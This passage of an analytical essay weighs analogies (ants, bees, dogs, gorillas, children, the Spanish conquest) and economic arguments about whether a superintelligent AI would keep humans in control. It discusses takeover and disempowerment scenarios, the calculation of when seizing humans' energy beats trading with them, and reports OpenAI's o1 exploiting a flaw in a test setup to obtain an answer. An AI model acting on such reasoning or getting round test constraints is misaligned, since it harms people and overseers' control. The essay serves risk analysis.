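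The deals Grace describes would leave the stronger party in charge. A cafeteria that hired a million ants to clean the floor would still choose its own menu, and the colony in the kitchen gets honey in exchange for leaving. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would kill people merely because they were weak, but a much weaker reason to expect it to leave them in control.

### Animals that understand people

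Some critics reply that people can communicate with many animals and still don't trade with them. A dog understands commands and rewards, but even one that earns a film studio millions is rewarded with biscuits. People made wolves more obedient by breeding them into animals that wanted to please, rather than by bargaining with them. Communication would not help a chimpanzee much either, since it can do few jobs that would cover the cost of feeding it and keeping its handlers safe.

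Bees are more obviously useful to people than ants are, because farmers need them to pollinate crops. Beekeepers house bees, treat their diseases and feed them through the winter. They also calm the bees with smoke, truck hives from orchard to orchard, replace the honey they take with sugar syrup, and kill queens whose colonies do badly. The bees' usefulness gives beekeepers a reason to keep them alive, but only in conditions that suit the beekeepers.

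Dogs do better because many owners care about them for their own sake, and will pay a vet far more than a replacement puppy would cost. If AI treated people as good owners treat dogs, people might be safe and comfortable, but they would also be permanently disempowered. Anyone who expects this outcome therefore accepts the strong conclusion of the argument about military AI.

The early history of dogs may be a better guide to a period when AI and humans still need each other. The first wolves to live near human camps probably got food and protection and could leave when they liked, which looks more like a trade. Their descendants lost that freedom as people became more powerful. This took thousands of years, but AI could change much faster.

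If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting people, supplying them with cattle blood might be cheaper than exterminating them, even for someone who cared nothing about mosquitoes. So a strong party will not necessarily use force just because it can. But people would have to supply the blood every year, so a one-time extermination could be cheaper over a long enough period. An AI that planned centuries ahead might make the same calculation about the land and energy that people use.

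### Hamburgers and cat videos

The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, gives economists a more general reason to expect trade between unequal partners. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the principle with a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is better at both, but it gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while the person gives up only one.

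Suppose the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, even though the person is worse at making both goods.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* uses this principle to argue that people's work would keep its value. A highly skilled worker who spends the day on an assembly line cannot also teach at a university, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to someone else. The same would apply to an AI as capable as a person. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* adds that, so far, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

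However, comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In the example, the AI would never give more than 20 joules' worth of hamburgers for a video, because it could make the video itself with 20 joules. The person gains from the trade only because she has her own energy supply. If she had to buy energy at the same price, she would use 10,000 joules to earn 20.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains how this could happen across a whole economy. In a competitive market, a wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and each extra worker adds less if the number of factories and the amount of land stay the same. In his model, wages are proportional to L<sup>a−1</sup>, where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, and a is between 0 and 1. If a is two-thirds, a thousandfold increase in workers, with nothing else changed, cuts wages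 to a tenth of their previous level.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. AI workers that cost less to run than a person costs to feed would remove this floor. Barnett thinks new inventions could keep wages high for many years after AI can do every job, but that invention must eventually slow while land and energy stay scarce. He puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

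Barnett stresses that people might still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity. But they would depend on someone to enforce their claims, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the courts, the police and the army.

### When taking pays better than trading

The AI in the hamburger example could gain much more by taking the person's energy than by trading with her. With the 10,000 joules she uses to make one video, it could make 500. Suppose she has enough energy for 100 videos a day. Trading with her saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, but taking her energy would give it a million. If the AI would lose only that day's trade by failing, it should attempt the theft whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. The article puts the threshold at one in 50,000, which seems to undercount what the AI gains from trade. Either way, the person is safe only if she can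 make an attack damaging to the AI or if the AI doesn't want to rob her. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem, which is again one of bargaining strength.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that Ricardo's key assumption was that countries could refuse any deal that left them worse off than self-sufficiency, a choice horses never had. According to a comment on the article, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. There are now more than six million, largely because people enjoy riding them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise warns that "no iron law of economics" ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough.

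Some optimists think a superintelligence would not take anything from people because the solar system has so much else to offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, would be about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky adds that offering the AI something in return would work only if it couldn't get the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources.

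Yudkowsky expects AI to want all the sunlight because companies train it to be persistent, and they would replace a system that was content with a single solar panel. As evidence, he cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. Like the rule-breaking incidents of 2026, this is evidence that a model will persist at a task, but not that it has any goal beyond the task.

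His comparison also depends on the AI being indifferent to humans, as he acknowledges, since Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. If keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, it would need to care about them only slightly to do so. That is more encouraging about survival than about control, because the AI could leave Earth some sunlight without taking orders from humans.

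### Gorillas, children and conquerors

Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, or gorillas trying to control humans. In both comparisons, humans are the less powerful side, but the comparisons differ in other ways, as do the other pairs in this table.

| Stronger and weaker party | Vast gap in power? | Is the stronger party indifferent? | Does the weaker have nothing to offer? |
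|---|---|---|---|
| People and ants | Yes | Mostly | No, but it cannot make a deal |
| Beekeepers and bees | Yes | No, they want honey and pollination | No |
| Owners and dogs | Yes | Usually not | No |
| People and gorillas | Yes | Some are | It has little except tourist appeal |
| Adults and small children | Yes | Rarely | It has little to trade |
| Spaniards and Aztecs in 1519 | No | No, they wanted gold and labour | No |

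Gorillas are stronger than people but now depend on them. Tegmark makes the same point about tigers, which he says humans control by being smarter. But an unarmed person would lose a fight with either animal. People came to dominate through tools, numbers and knowledge built up over thousands of years, so an AI would still need machines and energy, however intelligent it was. The gorillas' fate has also depended on what people wanted. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 to spend an hour with mountain gorillas, and the world's mountain gorilla population has grown to more than 1,000, while hunting and mining have reduced other gorilla populations. People decide, without negotiating, which forests the gorillas can keep.

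Children have almost no power over adults, but most adults look after them at great expense. This is the clearest evidence that those with far greater ability can be devoted to the weaker party rather than indifferent to it. But parents evolved strong feelings for their children, and neighbours and courts watch for parents who lack them. AI has no such evolutionary history, and humans, the weaker party, would have had to shape the stronger one.

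The Spanish conquest of Mexico doesn't fit any of the three claims. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, who were no more intelligent than the people they met. They had steel, horses and cannon, but in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. When the Spaniards returned in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies fought beside them. The conquerors wanted and took the Aztecs' gold and labour. Over the next century most of the indigenous population died, mainly of disease.

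A weaker people can therefore lose everything even when the gap in power is not vast, and having something valuable may make them a target. The disease is a disturbing parallel because no human virus could infect an AI, though a plague might also kill the people who keep its servers running. Trade did not protect Native Americans further north either, even though Europeans bought furs and deerskins from them for generations and seventeenth-century Massachusetts accepted their shell beads as legal money. Yudkowsky notes that their labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land.

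The weaker party does not control the stronger in any of these cases, but that is partly because people who worry about AI choose such examples. In most democracies, the army could overpower the government, yet it takes orders from civilians. This is probably the most relevant precedent for leaving the weaker side in charge of military AI. But it depends on loyalty to democratic institutions, which Forethought credits for the rarity of coups, and an AI would need some equivalent.

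### Ants did not build humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer calls the ant analogy "very much broken", because humans and ants both evolved, whereas AI is a human creation. Ants had no influence over what people would want, but AI developers choose what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward. Hawking made a similar point in the same Reddit session, saying that an AI could in principle have any goals because people would design it. However, developers do not fully control what they build. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals could lead to the same behaviour.

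Conitzer still finds the comparison useful for asking whether ants could have given humans sensible instructions. He imagines people who sincerely serve ants. In one story they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. In another they are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away but cannot use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse. An AI far beyond human understanding might fail people in similar ways even if it cared about them and obeyed them.

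These stories assume that the gap between AI and humans would be as large as the one between humans and ants, but Conitzer considers whether it might be smaller. Perhaps AI will understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of studying it. He doubts that progress would stop there, and finds it easier to imagine an AI that is far better than people at some things, such as speed or engineering, but worse at others. Such a system could still do enormous harm, but people might understand it well enough to bargain with it or stop it.

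Humans have not wiped out ants, which are tiny, live almost everywhere and need little that people want. In 2022 biologists estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person, though nobody knows whether their numbers are falling. But people need farmland, fresh water and a great deal of electricity, and a growing machine economy could compete with them for all of these. In this respect humans are more like the large animals that lost their habitat to farms than like ants.

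An analogy can disprove a general claim. The anthill disproves the claim that only a hostile AI could be dangerous, and parents disprove the claim that the strong never care for the weak. But neither analogy shows how likely an outcome is, because people choose the analogy that fits the outcome they already expect. To judge the fifth premise, researchers need to find out what AI systems come to care about in training, and whether they still care about it once they no longer need people's help. The second question is harder to test, because the systems researchers would have to study still need that help.
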